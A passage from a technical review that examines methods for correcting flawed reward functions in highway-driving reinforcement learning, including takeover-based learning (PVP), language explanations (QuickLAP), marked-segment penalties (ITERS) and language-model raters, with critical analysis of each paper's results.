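Jiang and colleagues argue that the proxy reward and the corrections can make up for each other's errors, because these probably occur in different states. They call this an intuition and say their experiments confirm it. They leave for future work a theory of which flaws in the reward and the labels would guarantee that the two make up for each other's errors.

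The benefit of combining the proxy reward with corrective actions depends on whether the reward and the labeler err in different states. Suppose, for illustration, that each favours the wrong action in 20% of states. Both are wrong in 4% of states if their errors are independent, but in 20% if their errors always coincide, in which case combining them gains nothing.

Even if the two sources err independently, exactly one of them is wrong in 32% of states in the example. Training then needs to follow the other source, but ICoPro has no way to determine which one that is. Jiang and colleagues note that a designer could reweight the losses if one source seemed less reliable, but the new weights would apply to every state, whereas on a highway one would rather trust the reward about collisions and the person about overtaking.

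When a correction and the proxy reward disagree, the outcome depends on whether the state has a label. Suppose a labeler's correction sends the car into a gap that is too small. The car tries it in a later round and crashes, and the reward losses lower the value of similar manoeuvres. But the bad correction stays in the store, and the next fitting phase trains on it again. The reward can limit how far the mistake spreads to other gaps, but it is unlikely to override the label in the labeled state.

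In states without a human label, pseudo-labels may be too weak to counter a reward that makes a bad habit look many points better than the alternative. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, while the gradient of the margin loss stays the same size however far the pseudo-labeled action's value has fallen behind. Jiang and colleagues didn't test ICoPro on a reward that training exploits as thoroughly as the speed reward on the blocked on-ramp. Their algorithm also requires a short list of actions, so it would need changes before it could control the accelerations in that task.

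In some states, both sources are wrong. Such states may be common in practice, because the same people usually write the reward and the instructions for labelers, and a designer who forgets something in one will probably forget it in the other. In the human study, a car that cuts in just ahead of another vehicle without touching it satisfies both the reward and the instructions.

The simulated experiments can't show whether this intuition is right, because they judge a policy mainly by how closely it matches the labeler. By that standard, the highway labeler makes no mistakes except the added random errors, so it has no systematic mistakes for the reward to correct. A better test would use three rewards, one that defines good driving and two flawed copies of it. The labeler would be trained on one copy and the learner on the other. In the first case, the flaws would matter in different situations,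 such as merging traffic for one copy and slow trucks for the other. In the second, both flaws would matter in the same situation. If the intuition is right, ICoPro should outperform both of its sources in the first case and lose most of that advantage in the second.

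## Learn from a person who takes the wheel

A correction chosen from a recording comes too late to change that drive, but a person who takes the wheel can prevent a crash if they react fast enough. The algorithm then has data on where the person's action led, but not on where the car's overridden action would have led.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the driving matches the person's preferences. If that is right, supervision labels all of the driving, including the stretches where the person does nothing.

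### Does silence mean consent?

How much an algorithm can learn from the absence of a takeover depends on how closely the person is watching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of short stretches of driving are bad, and that an attentive supervisor takes over in nine out of ten bad stretches and never in a good one. The chance that a stretch without a takeover was bad is then about 1%. If the supervisor looks away half the time, that chance rises to about 6%, so the algorithm learns much less when nobody takes over. Real inattention is probably worse than this, because people stop paying attention when the car is doing something dull, such as following a truck for a minute.

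Even an attentive person may put up with driving they dislike. Peng and colleagues told their drivers to take over when there was danger, when the car broke a traffic rule, and whenever they would have driven differently. But they also report that most takeovers happen in near-accidents or when the car is performing poorly. The absence of a takeover is therefore better evidence that the driving was safe than that the person liked it.

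An appendix to the paper shows how much depends on attention. Let $\kappa$ be the share of steps in which the car does something undesired and the person lets it, $\epsilon$ the person's own error rate, and $\psi$ the share of steps in which the person drives. The discounted number of undesired actions during training is then at most

$$\frac{\kappa+\epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, $\psi$ was 0.37. If $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ are both 1%, the bound is 1.4 undesired actions. It rises to 2.9 if $\epsilon$ is 5%, or to 5.4 if $\kappa$ is 5% instead. They assume that both are small and list the need for an attentive person as a limitation, but they don't measure either. In a simulator, one could measure missed takeovers by occasionally making the car do something plainly wrong and counting how often the person fails to take over.

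### Proxy value propagation

Peng and colleagues' method, proxy value propagation (PVP), turns takeovers into Q-values without using a reward:

1. The policy drives, and every step goes into a store.
2. When the person presses a button, they control the car. A second store records their action and the one the policy would have taken.
3. After each step, training draws half a batch from each store and updates the Q-values.

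The equal halves matter because takeovers become rare as the car improves. In an earlier method that mixed all the data, the policy sometimes forgot how to pull away from a standstill, even though the person had demonstrated it several times.

For steps in which the person is driving, with $a_h$ for their action and $a_n$ for the policy's, the loss is

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

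This pulls the value of the person's action towards 1 and that of the rejected action towards −1. A second loss covers all steps, including those without a takeover:

$$\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

It is the usual squared error with the reward removed. The only values it can spread are those that came from the labels.

Suppose the car is closing in on a truck at 5 metres per second and makes one decision per second:

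| State | What happens | Labels | Values after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 25 m ahead | The car idles and nobody takes over | none | idle: about 0.99 |
| Truck 20 m ahead | The policy picks "idle", but the person takes over and moves left | left +1, idle −1 | left: about 1, idle: about −1 |
| Left lane | The policy picks "right", but the person speeds up | faster +1, right −1 | faster: about 1, right: about −1 |

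The policy now moves left when the truck is 20 metres ahead. The first state has no label, so its value is 0.99 times the highest value in the next state. Ten steps further back, the value would be about 0.9.

The −1 doesn't spread back to earlier steps in the same way, because the target uses only the best action in the next state. In the version for continuous controls, the target uses the policy's own action, so a −1 can spread back until the policy has learned to avoid it. This is a weakness when people react late. If the mistake was to speed up towards the truck one step before the takeover, speeding up also gets a value of 0.99. Peng and colleagues note that their method doesn't explicitly account for human delay, while an older method, COACH, does.

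The labels can also cancel out if the person is still driving but the policy would now choose exactly the same action. The first loss then pulls that action's value towards both 1 and −1, so it settles at 0. This could happen often during a long takeover with five possible actions, but should be rarer with continuous steering.

Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler design, which gives a reward of +1 for every step in which the person drives, but the policy learned nothing useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that drives so badly that the person never lets go of the wheel gets a return of 100, so this reward encourages bad driving. A reward of −1 for the rejected action wouldn't fit ordinary Q-learning either, because nobody knows which state that action would have led to.

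### How well PVP drives

Five college students, all with a driving licence and video game experience, trained the policies. The main test was in MetaDrive, in heavy traffic with obstacles and parked cars, where a step lasts a tenth of a second. These are the results for drivers using a keyboard:

| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Reached destination | Crashes per test drive | Crashes in training |
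|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% | 0.90 | 77 |
| PVP plus the simulator's reward | 40,000 | 12,800 | 76% | 0.77 | 30 |
| PVP without the second loss | 40,500 | 13,500 | 22% | 1.28 | 70 |
| IWR (imitation weighted towards takeovers) | 45,000 | 35,800 | 47% | 1.46 | 52 |
| TD3 (reward only) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 70% | 0.47 | 1,740 |
| SAC (reward only) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 82% | 0.73 | 2,760 |
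| A person driving | – | 30,000 | 97% | 0.39 | – |

PVP needed about 67 minutes of simulated driving, with a person at the controls for 24 of them. That is far denser feedback than its adaptations received in the ICoPro experiments. Success fell to 22% without the second loss, which spreads the labels to other states.

PVP's safety results are less impressive. Its cars reached their destination more often than TD3's but crashed nearly twice as much on the way. With a gamepad, PVP reached 92% success but still had 1.31 crashes per drive, so a car can evidently hit something, carry on and count as successful. PVP had few training crashes mostly because its training was short. It had 1.9 crashes per thousand steps and TD3 had 1.7, although TD3 probably crashed more often than that early on. A better interface greatly reduced training crashes, and drivers with a steering wheel had only 12 in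 40,000 steps.

The reported scores come from the best saved version of each policy, so they are somewhat inflated for all the methods. Peng and colleagues ran the methods that use human drivers fewer times than the methods that learn only from reward, and several rows of the table have no measure of variation.

They tested PVP in two other driving simulators. In a small town in CARLA, PVP completed 73% of routes after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for IWR and none for TD3 after a million steps. When the policy chose its actions partly at random, success fell to 20%, and the drivers complained that the car swerved too suddenly for them to react. In the game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned a task with medium traffic in 16 minutes, with 1,200 steps of human driving.

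### What is lost without the reward

Dropping the reward removes the need to choose weights, along with any loopholes in them. A car can't raise its score by blocking an on-ramp if nothing scores the average speed. But neither loss penalizes a crash that the person fails to prevent. The labels don't show how bad a mistake was, since the policy's action gets −1 whether it would have hit a pedestrian or braked a little late. The policy also has little basis for driving better than its supervisor, so if the person always slows down behind trucks, the car will too.

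Adding the reward should therefore reduce crashes, and in MetaDrive crashes did fall, in both training and testing. But fewer cars reached their destination there, and in CARLA the success rate fell from 73% to 47%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the reward doesn't match human preferences. Another possible cause is the mismatch in scale that probably hurt PVP-IR on highway-env, since a whole drive in MetaDrive can earn several hundred points. Neither comparison shows what a carefully scaled crash penalty would do.

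### Extend the takeover into the future

A good supervisor takes over early, so the stored data contain many safe states and few of the dangerous ones the car was heading for. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predictions to fill this gap. Once a second, the program calculates where the car will be over the next second if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path looks bad, the supervisor takes over.

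At every step of the takeover, the program predicts four more states, covering the next 0.4 seconds, as if the policy's action had continued. It assumes that the person would prefer their own current action in each of them. One step of human driving therefore yields five comparisons, and each adds the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n\mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to an action, $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss shrinks as the person's action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A second loss trains the policy to imitate what the person did in the real states.

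Neither loss uses the steps without a takeover, so this method never treats silence as consent. If the person misses a mistake, the algorithm loses a lesson but doesn't learn a wrong one. (A missed takeover can still cause a crash, of course.)

The weak point is the assumption that the person's current action will also suit future states. A gentle turn that works 20 metres from the truck may be too gentle at 10 metres. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that captures the resulting trade-off. Predicting further ahead covers more of the states the car would get into, but makes the person's current action a worse guide to them. In MetaDrive, success rose as the prediction horizon grew from two steps to four and eventually fell at longer horizons.

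Five students with driving licences also trained these policies, for 10,000 steps each. The cars reached their destination in 76% of test drives after 2,900 steps of human driving. PVP reached 46% with 4,900 human steps, and the next best method, Thrifty-DAgger, reached 45% with 3,200. The comparison mainly measures speed of learning, since PVP had only a quarter of the training that gave it 86% in its own paper. The results tables also leave out crashes in testing, which is a serious omission given that PVP had 92% success with more than one crash per drive.

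A second experiment replaced the students with a simulated driver, a policy trained for 20 million steps. The driver took over when the car's predicted path included a crash or left the road, or when the car was too slow. The new method reached 80% success after 1,200 steps of simulated takeovers, compared with 56% for PVP after 2,500. Every method used the same takeover rule, so the advantage must come from the training, not from the display alone. But the simulated driver never looks away, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of inattention.

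The predictions normally come from running the simulator ahead, which a real car can't do. Cai and colleagues also tried a simple formula that predicts the car's own motion and treats all other traffic as stationary, and the success rate barely changed (78% instead of 81%). On a highway, this formula could predict collisions that wouldn't happen. If a car doing 25 metres per second were 20 metres behind a truck doing 22, the formula would predict a crash within a second, but the gap would shrink by only 3 metres in that second.

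### Decide when to trust the reward

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of MetaDrive, reintroduce the written reward once the person is no longer involved in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage, a person trains a policy with a version of PVP whose network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each value. Meanwhile, a separate network learns to predict the return under the written reward, also with a standard deviation.

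In the second stage, the algorithm makes a copy of the policy and trains the copy on the reward. At every step, it compares the predicted returns of the two policies' actions, $Q_r$ for the copy and $Q_g$ for the human-guided original, and calculates the probability that the copy's action is better:

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_r-Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The copy drives only if $P$ is above 85%. In one example, the copy's action has a predicted return of 33 and the original's has 30. If both standard deviations are 2, $P$ is 86% and the copy drives. If both are 4, $P$ is 70% and the original drives.

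This protects the car from a reward-trained policy that hasn't learned enough yet, but not from a bad reward, because both predictions are in units of that reward. On the blocked on-ramp, the network could come to predict with high confidence that stopping scores higher, and control would pass to the policy that stops. The paper's proof that the combined policy can't do much worse than the human-guided one uses an upper bound where it needs a lower one, so the experiments are better evidence.

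The experiments took place in MetaDrive, on maps with straight roads, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. The drivers used a steering wheel, and Li and colleagues don't report how many drivers took part. After 50,000 steps, 15,000 of them driven by a person, the first-stage policy reached its destination in 83% of test drives and had 0.31 crashes per drive. Another 950,000 steps without a person raised the success rate to 91% and lowered crashes to 0.16 per drive. DSAC, a standard algorithm trained on the reward alone for a million steps, had a 77% success rate and 0.47 crashes per drive. It crashed about 7,400 times in training, compared with 176 times for the full method.

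Li and colleagues list PVP at 81% and 0.898 crashes per drive, with a margin of 0.15 on the crash figure. Peng and colleagues published the same crash figure and margin for their keyboard experiment. Li and colleagues may have carried the figure over from there, so the apparent safety improvement over PVP is doubtful. The improvement between the first and second stages doesn't depend on it.

When training moved to the second stage, the policy's test reward initially fell by 20%, compared with 50% when the algorithm ignored the standard deviations and 70% when the copy drove all the time. However, the second stage can teach manoeuvres that a cautious supervisor wouldn't show. In one congested scene, the first-stage policy slowed down and waited, while the final one accelerated at the right moment and overtook. Many highway policies lack this behaviour, although a single example doesn't show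 how often it happens or how safe it is.

The group also trained a real vehicle for about 100,000 steps on the campus roads of Tianjin University, with an operator ready to take over. The vehicle completed its training route, yielded to a pedestrian and got through a busy intersection on a route it hadn't trained on. The paper describes these as examples and gives no success or takeover rates.

Little of this evidence comes from highways. The straight roads and ramps in MetaDrive are the closest match, but none of the three papers reports success by type of road, so a policy could still merge badly despite doing well overall. Grand Theft Auto V has highways, and Peng and colleagues' demonstration video shows PVP driving smoothly on one. The CARLA task and the campus test involve much slower traffic.

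### Say why you steered

A takeover shows what the person did but not why. If the car is heading for a traffic cone at the edge of its lane and the person steers left, they may want more distance from the cone, or they may prefer the left lane. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the person explain while steering, for example by saying "Steer clear of the cone".

QuickLAP keeps a written reward with up to six features, such as speed, lane position and distance from cones. It learns only their weights, and a planner then chooses the path with the highest score. After each correction, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the transcribed words and the change in each feature. It first marks the features that the person is talking about. In a second call, it suggests a change $\mu_i$ to each weight and gives its confidence. The new weight is

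$$\theta_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is how much the steering changed feature $i$. $\sigma_i^2$ is close to 0 when the language model is confident and large when it isn't. With the published settings, $\Lambda_i$ is 1 for a feature that the person mentioned and a million for the others, which holds their weights almost still.

In the cone scene, suppose the steering improves the cone feature by 0.3 and worsens the lane feature by 0.2. For the clear sentence, the language model marks only the cone, suggests a change of 1.5 and is 80% confident. For a vague "Be careful", it marks both features, suggests a change of 1 for the cone and none for the lane, and is 20% confident. With these invented inputs, the formula gives:

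| Feedback | Change in cone weight | Change in lane weight |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Steering and "Steer clear of the cone" | +1.40 | 0.00 |
| Steering and "Be careful" | +0.33 | −0.19 |

The algorithm wrongly infers from the steering alone that the person cares less about staying in lane. The clear sentence prevents this error, but the vague one changes very little.

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with a program that supplied both the steering and the sentences. Compared with learning from steering alone, QuickLAP cut the error in the learned weights by over 70%, the reduction claimed in the paper's summary, in the two scenes with two lanes. The reductions were 23% and 35% in the scenes with three and four lanes and other cars, which look more like a highway.

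They then recruited 15 non-experts, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator. Each participant watched the desired driving, tried to teach it to the car, and watched the result. They did this once with each of three methods: steering alone, QuickLAP, and a version that used only the language model's suggestions to change the weights. The weights learned with QuickLAP had a lower error than those learned with steering alone (p = 0.040) or the language-only version (p = 0.015). Participants also preferred QuickLAP to both, and found it more understandable and collaborative than steering alone. They didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

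These results are encouraging but tentative. The significant p-values lie between 0.015 and 0.048. Unless these values were already corrected for multiple testing, a strict correction for the eight comparisons would leave none of them significant. The researchers also chose the goal, as in Jiang and colleagues' user study, so the participants weren't necessarily teaching their own preferences.

The study revealed problems that simulated labelers rarely have. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another pronounced "cone" as "coin", but QuickLAP handled both. People also gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any single feature. Abi Nader and colleagues think this is why the language-only version did worse with people than in simulation.

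Processing an explanation takes roughly 3 to 6 seconds, including about a second to record it. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 90 to 180 metres in that time, so the person has to steer around the cone in front of them, and the explanation can only help with later cones.

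## Turn marked segments and ratings into a reward term

Someone watching a recording has more time to explain a problem than a driver approaching a cone 100 metres ahead. The viewer can stop the video, mark the segment they disliked and say what was wrong with it. Training then requires converting a few such marks into a reward value for every second of driving, including those nobody watched.

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, by Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, describes ITERS, a method that keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned penalty for driving that resembles the marked segments.

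### From a mark to a penalty

Suppose the car moves left, right and left again on an empty road, and the user finds this annoying. ITERS deals with the complaint in a cycle:

1. The policy trains for a while, 10,000 steps in the highway experiment.
2. The program records some drives and shows the user the ten that score highest on the current reward.
3. The user marks where the unwanted driving starts and ends, up to five steps, and gives a reason. The reason can be a feature of the state (the car's sideways position), an action (steering left) or a rule (more than a certain number of speed changes).
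4. The program makes 10,000 copies of the marked stretch. It keeps whatever the user named and randomizes the rest.
5. A neural network, $R_s$, learns to predict how many times the user has marked a stretch like this one.
6. Training resumes with the network's output as a penalty, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied or the rounds run out.

The reward for each step is then

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t) - \lambda R_s(\text{the last few steps})$$

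where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the hand-written reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign in front of $\lambda$. But their text calls the term a penalty, the network predicts a number of marks, and all the weights they test are positive. With a plus sign, the car would earn extra reward for whatever the user disliked, so the minus sign is presumably what they meant.

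The copies in step 4 make the user's reason valuable because they show the same zigzag at random speeds among randomly placed cars, so the network learns that only the zigzag matters. Guan, Verma and Guo (2020) had used the same method for single actions in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their trainers labeled an action good or bad and marked the relevant parts of the image, and the program altered only the other parts. The program learned significantly better than methods that used only the good-or-bad labels.

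Randomizing the traffic, however, assumes that the zigzag is equally bad whatever the other cars are doing, but zigzagging is reasonable if the driver is avoiding two braking cars. Many of the random copies must also be physically impossible, with cars on top of each other. Gajcin and colleagues hope to generate more realistic copies in future work.

The network also needs examples of driving that nobody marked. ITERS takes the first of these from a policy fully trained on the flawed reward and gives them all a count of zero. That policy produces the unwanted behavior, so some of the zeros are wrong. ITERS raises a stretch's count when a later mark matches it on the feature the user named. Until then, the network trains on contradictory examples.

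Explanations can accompany other kinds of feedback too. *Tell me why* (2024) attaches them to individual steps when people compare trajectories. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about before it asks for a demonstration. The user study was designed so that the robot always named the right feature, so it tests whether people give better demonstrations when they know what is missing. A real system would also have to identify what is missing.

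### Too many lane changes

The highway experiment uses highway-env with four lanes. The reward combines avoiding other vehicles with keeping a suitable speed, and includes no penalty for changing lanes. A policy trained on it changes lanes more often than one trained with that penalty. This is probably because two actions can have nearly equal Q-values, as in the earlier overtaking example, and nothing in this reward favours staying in the same lane.

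A program simulated the user, as in all the paper's experiments. It marked as undesirable every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes and gave the car's sideways position as the reason. Gajcin and colleagues tested three penalty weights (0.5, 1 and 2), running 50 rounds of 10,000 steps for each, with three random seeds per weight. With a weight of 2, lane changes fell to the level of a policy trained on the true reward. The two smaller weights did not reduce them enough within 50 rounds.

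The other two tasks needed far fewer marks. In one, an agent on a grid kept turning on the spot because turning carried no penalty. In the other, a shop placed too many orders because its reward left out delivery costs.

| Task | What the simulated user objected to | Reason given | Best weight | Marks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Four turns in a row | The actions | 0.1 | 3 |
| Inventory | More than five orders in a week | A rule that counts orders | 0.5 | 4.34 |
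| Highway | More than two lane changes in five steps | Sideways position | 2 | 123.33 |

Gajcin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the bad driving. There is one way to turn four times in a row, and eight ways to choose six or seven days of the week for orders. On a four-lane road, a car can make three or more lane changes in five decisions in 332 ways, counting each starting lane separately. The highway state is also continuous, which makes it harder for the network to recognize a new variation.

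The type of reason probably also matters. When the reason names the sideways position, every copy keeps the same path across the lanes, so 10,000 copies of a left-right-left sequence starting in the second lane include no right-left-right sequence starting in the third. A rule such as "more than two lane changes" would have produced copies of every variation from a single mark. ITERS allows such rules, and the paper gives one for speed changes as an example, but the highway experiment didn't use one.

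The totals aren't counted the same way either. On the grid, the program marked at most one stretch per round, while on the highway it marked every one, including those that overlapped. A car that changes lanes every second for ten seconds produces six marks, where a person would probably make one or two. But the count leaves out the time spent watching. At ten drives per round, 50 rounds take about five and a half hours to watch if each drive lasts the simulator's default 40 seconds.

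Gajcin and colleagues plotted the true reward for the grid and the inventory. For the highway they plotted lane changes, because the policies' normalized rewards were too close together to tell apart on a graph. Lane changes are a reasonable way to show that the habit went away. But the close rewards also mean that the habit had barely lowered the true reward, which is the experimenters' own definition of good driving. And a graph of lane changes doesn't show whether the corrected car still overtakes, how fast it drives or how often it crashes.

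### When the penalty is too strong

On the grid, the largest weight, 0.2, worked less well than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues believe that a strong penalty can discourage even the best behaviour, because it greatly lowers the reward for every action.

The same could happen on the highway. Highway-env normally scales its reward to between 0 and 1 per step. With a weight of 2, a stretch that the user has marked once subtracts 2 points per step, more than the car can earn in that step. Because the network predicts the number of marks, the penalty grows each time the user marks the stretch again, reaching 10 points per step after five rounds. Three lane changes in consecutive seconds stay within the five-second window for three seconds, so the total penalty is 30 points. That is more than the roughly 25 points that overtaking a slow car was worth over a whole drive in the earlier example.

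This is a problem because the penalty can also apply to ordinary passing. Passing a truck and moving back takes two lane changes, which the simulated user accepts, and the network has to distinguish them from the three that count as weaving. If it penalizes passing often enough, the policy earns more reward by staying behind the truck.

The penalty depends on the last few steps, but the state described in the paper contains only current positions and speeds. The policy therefore can't distinguish its first lane change in a minute from its third in five seconds, so it can only learn to change lanes less in general. Adding a count of recent lane changes to the state would probably help. Plotting average speed next to the lane changes would help show whether the car has become too cautious.

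Choosing the weight is also easier in an experiment than in practice. Gajcin and colleagues tried several values by hand and compared the results with a policy trained on the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have. They suggest adjusting the weight automatically during training but haven't tried it.

### Biased raters, simulated

ITERS learns whatever the user marks, so a user with unusual standards will train a car to drive unusually. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, propose using a language model to replace the human ratings or to find and correct the biased ones. They tested this on highway-env, and their abstract reports that biased human feedback lowered the average reward by nearly 94%.

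No person gave any of that feedback. The "human" raters are three tables of points for lane changes, collision risk and speed, which Nazir and Banerjee call ideal, aggressive and reckless adaptive. Adding up the entries for two kinds of driving, both at high speed in light traffic, shows how biased the last two are:

| What the car does | Ideal | Aggressive | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane, no collision risk | 5 | −2 | −3 |
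| Changes lanes three times, collision less than half a second away | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Nazir and Banerjee say the profiles draw on research into risky driving styles, and describe the experiments as evidence about "even minor biases". But hardly any impatient driver would rate an imminent collision above a clear road. An earlier version of the paper had a "conservative" rater instead of the reckless one, and it gave lane changes the same points as the aggressive rater did.

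In each experiment, one policy generates driving data, a rater adds its points to the reward, and a second policy trains on the result. Some runs use the points directly. Others first train a network to imitate the rater, as ITERS does. In the remaining two, a Mistral language model without special training either supplies the ratings itself or checks the rule-based ones for bias so that the program can correct them. These are the results after 10,000 training steps, where a drive can last at most 40 steps:

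| Source of the ratings | Average length of a drive | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal rater | 40.0 | 28.472 |
| Language model | 40.0 | 28.472 |
| Rule-based ratings corrected by the language model | 40.0 | 28.472 |
| Network trained on the ideal rater | 40.0 | 27.608 |
| Aggressive rater | 7.0 | 5.863 |
| Reckless rater | 3.0 | 1.840 |
| Network trained on the aggressive rater | 40.0 | 29.431 |
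| Network trained on the reckless rater | 34.4 | 25.448 |

The 94% is the drop from the ideal rater to the reckless one. Most of it comes from crashing early, since the reckless car earns 0.61 points per step before it crashes, compared with 0.71 for the ideal car. The aggressive car earns more per step than either, at 0.84. The experiment therefore confirms that a car crashes if you reward it for driving dangerously, which one would expect from the points alone.

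The three identical scores are more puzzling, because policies trained on different ratings should differ at least in the third decimal unless they drive in exactly the same way. All three also score 0 on the paper's measure of bad driving, which counts lane changes, low-reward steps, collisions and changes of speed. Taken literally, this means they never changed lane or speed. Perhaps they all learned to sit in one lane and do nothing, which 10,000 steps of training might well produce without any ratings. Nazir and Banerjee interpret the identical scores as evidence that a language model can match unbiased human feedback, but they don't report a run without feedback, which would have shown whether the ratings made any difference.

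The same gap makes the networks hard to interpret. Nazir and Banerjee suggest that a learned network can buffer against biased ratings, and the network trained on the aggressive rater's ratings has the highest return in the table. But a network that had learned almost nothing from the ratings would look equally resilient to their bias.

Of two harder tests, one had a congested right lane and the other had a slow vehicle straight ahead. The language model and the ideal rater again had identical scores, but this time the drives ended after about 20 of the 40 steps on average. So both kinds of rating produced policies that usually crashed when the car needed to overtake.

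A second test used a simulated robot arm, where scores closer to zero are better. The language model did best at −11.6, and the ideal rater scored −38.2. The reckless rater scored −30.0, a 21% improvement on the ideal rater that the paper reports as a 21% degradation. The labels "ideal" and "biased" do not seem to indicate which rater scored better in these tables.

### A language model that scores every step

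*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what language models reward on a highway, using two models small enough to run on a single graphics card, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. During training, the model received the car's action, along with its speed and the time to collision in its lane before and after the action, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The prompt put collision avoidance first, followed by a speed of about 30 metres per second if safe, and smooth, human-like driving. Again, no people gave ratings, and the finished policy drives without the language model.

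Anvar and colleagues combined the score $s$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the simulator's reward $R$ in three ways. They added the two, averaged them, or subtracted 0.5 from the score before adding it and rescaled the total. These are the results for the standard highway after 50,000 steps, from 100 test drives each:

| Reward | Drives without a crash | Lane changes per drive | Average speed |
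|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 89% | 4.47 | 26.8 m/s |
| With Gemma, added | 95% | 2.45 | 22.3 m/s |
| With Gemma, averaged | 99% | 1.15 | 22.6 m/s |
| With Gemma, centred | 97% | 0.68 | 22.2 m/s |
| With Qwen, added | 91% | 2.07 | 23.2 m/s |
| With Qwen, averaged | 57% | 7.83 | 27.8 m/s |
| With Qwen, centred | 80% | 8.22 | 27.0 m/s |

With Gemma's scores, the cars drove slowly and carefully every time, despite the request for 30 metres per second. Qwen's results depend heavily on the combination method, and Anvar and colleagues discuss the three methods as different ways to balance safety and speed.

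The methods are nearly the same, though. The centred total, $R+s-0.5$, runs from −0.5 to 1.5, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives $(R+s)/2$, which is the average. The plain sum is twice the average, which can affect training but not which policies are best. So unless the code does something else, 57% and 80% are two results for the same reward. With 100 test drives each, the gap is too large to be luck in testing, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. The slowness with Gemma is consistent enough to believe, but most of the other differences in the comparison are not.

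It's also unclear how much of the safety comes from differences in the model's scores. The scores are never negative, so they reward staying on the road much as the added constant in PR3 does. Replacing each score with the average score would separate the two effects.

When the language models controlled the car themselves, they drove extremely cautiously. Gemma avoided a crash in 94% of drives on a lighter version of the highway, but it averaged 20.5 metres per second and never changed lanes. Driving this slowly partly exploits the simulator, because the other traffic pulls ahead and leaves the car by itself. In one test case, a collision was one second away in the current lane and four seconds away in the right lane. Both models slowed down, although they had been prompted to prefer the safest lane in such a case.

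### What a language model can stand in for

Larger models would probably follow the prompt better, but neither paper tested one. Even a larger model couldn't detect that the car had just cut someone off, or had changed lanes four times in ten seconds, if it were given only the speed and the time to collision in one lane. A longer description would fix this if it included the relevant details.

The absence of a real person is harder to fix. Calling a rating biased requires a standard of good driving, and in Nazir and Banerjee's paper that standard is another hand-written table. The table deducts a point for two lane changes, the number needed to pass a truck and move back. Someone who likes brisk driving could give low ratings to every car that waits behind trucks, and a language model that "corrected" those ratings would replace the preference they were meant to convey. It would be safer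 to have the model flag contradictory ratings and ask the person what they meant.

Language models also make plain mistakes. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that training on their feedback works poorly when it contains errors. It proposes adding the feedback as *potential-based shaping*, in which each state gets a value $\Phi$ and the car receives

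$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

on top of its reward. Over a whole drive these terms cancel, apart from the first state and the last. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every drive, the extra reward is the same whatever the car does in between, so a wrong rating can slow down learning but can't change which policy is best. Unfortunately, a correct rating can't change it either. If the reward ignores lane changes, the best policy will go on ignoring them. This kind of shaping is suited to a car that is slow to learn the right goal, whereas the lane-change penalty in ITERS exists to change the goal.

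A more promising approach is to have a language model write the reward function while people judge the results, as Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) do. ITERS could use a language model similarly. If a user complained that the car "keeps weaving", the model could turn the complaint into a rule against more than two lane changes in five seconds, without the user having to name a feature or write the rule. It could then show the user a few recordings that break the rule and a few that don't, and the user would still have to decide whether two is the right limit.

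## Repair the reward with comparisons against a reference policy

Marks and rules work well for faults that show up within a few seconds, such as weaving. The blocked on-ramp is harder to mark, because a car that stops on a ramp for ten seconds may just be waiting for a gap. But anyone who watches a whole drive where the cars merge and another where they never do can tell which is better.

The designer can often get the better drive for a comparison from a *reference policy*, an existing policy that drives acceptably, usually because it imitates human drivers or a model of them. The designer can penalize the new policy for straying too far from this reference, or can ask people to compare the two policies' drives and use their answers to correct the reward.

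### When a proxy reward is hackable

Designers tend to choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour, Laidlaw and colleagues argue, and picking a score that captures what they want there. They turn this into a definition. Take the states and actions that occur when the reference policy drives, and compute the proxy reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ for each. The score is a reasonable proxy if the two correlate:

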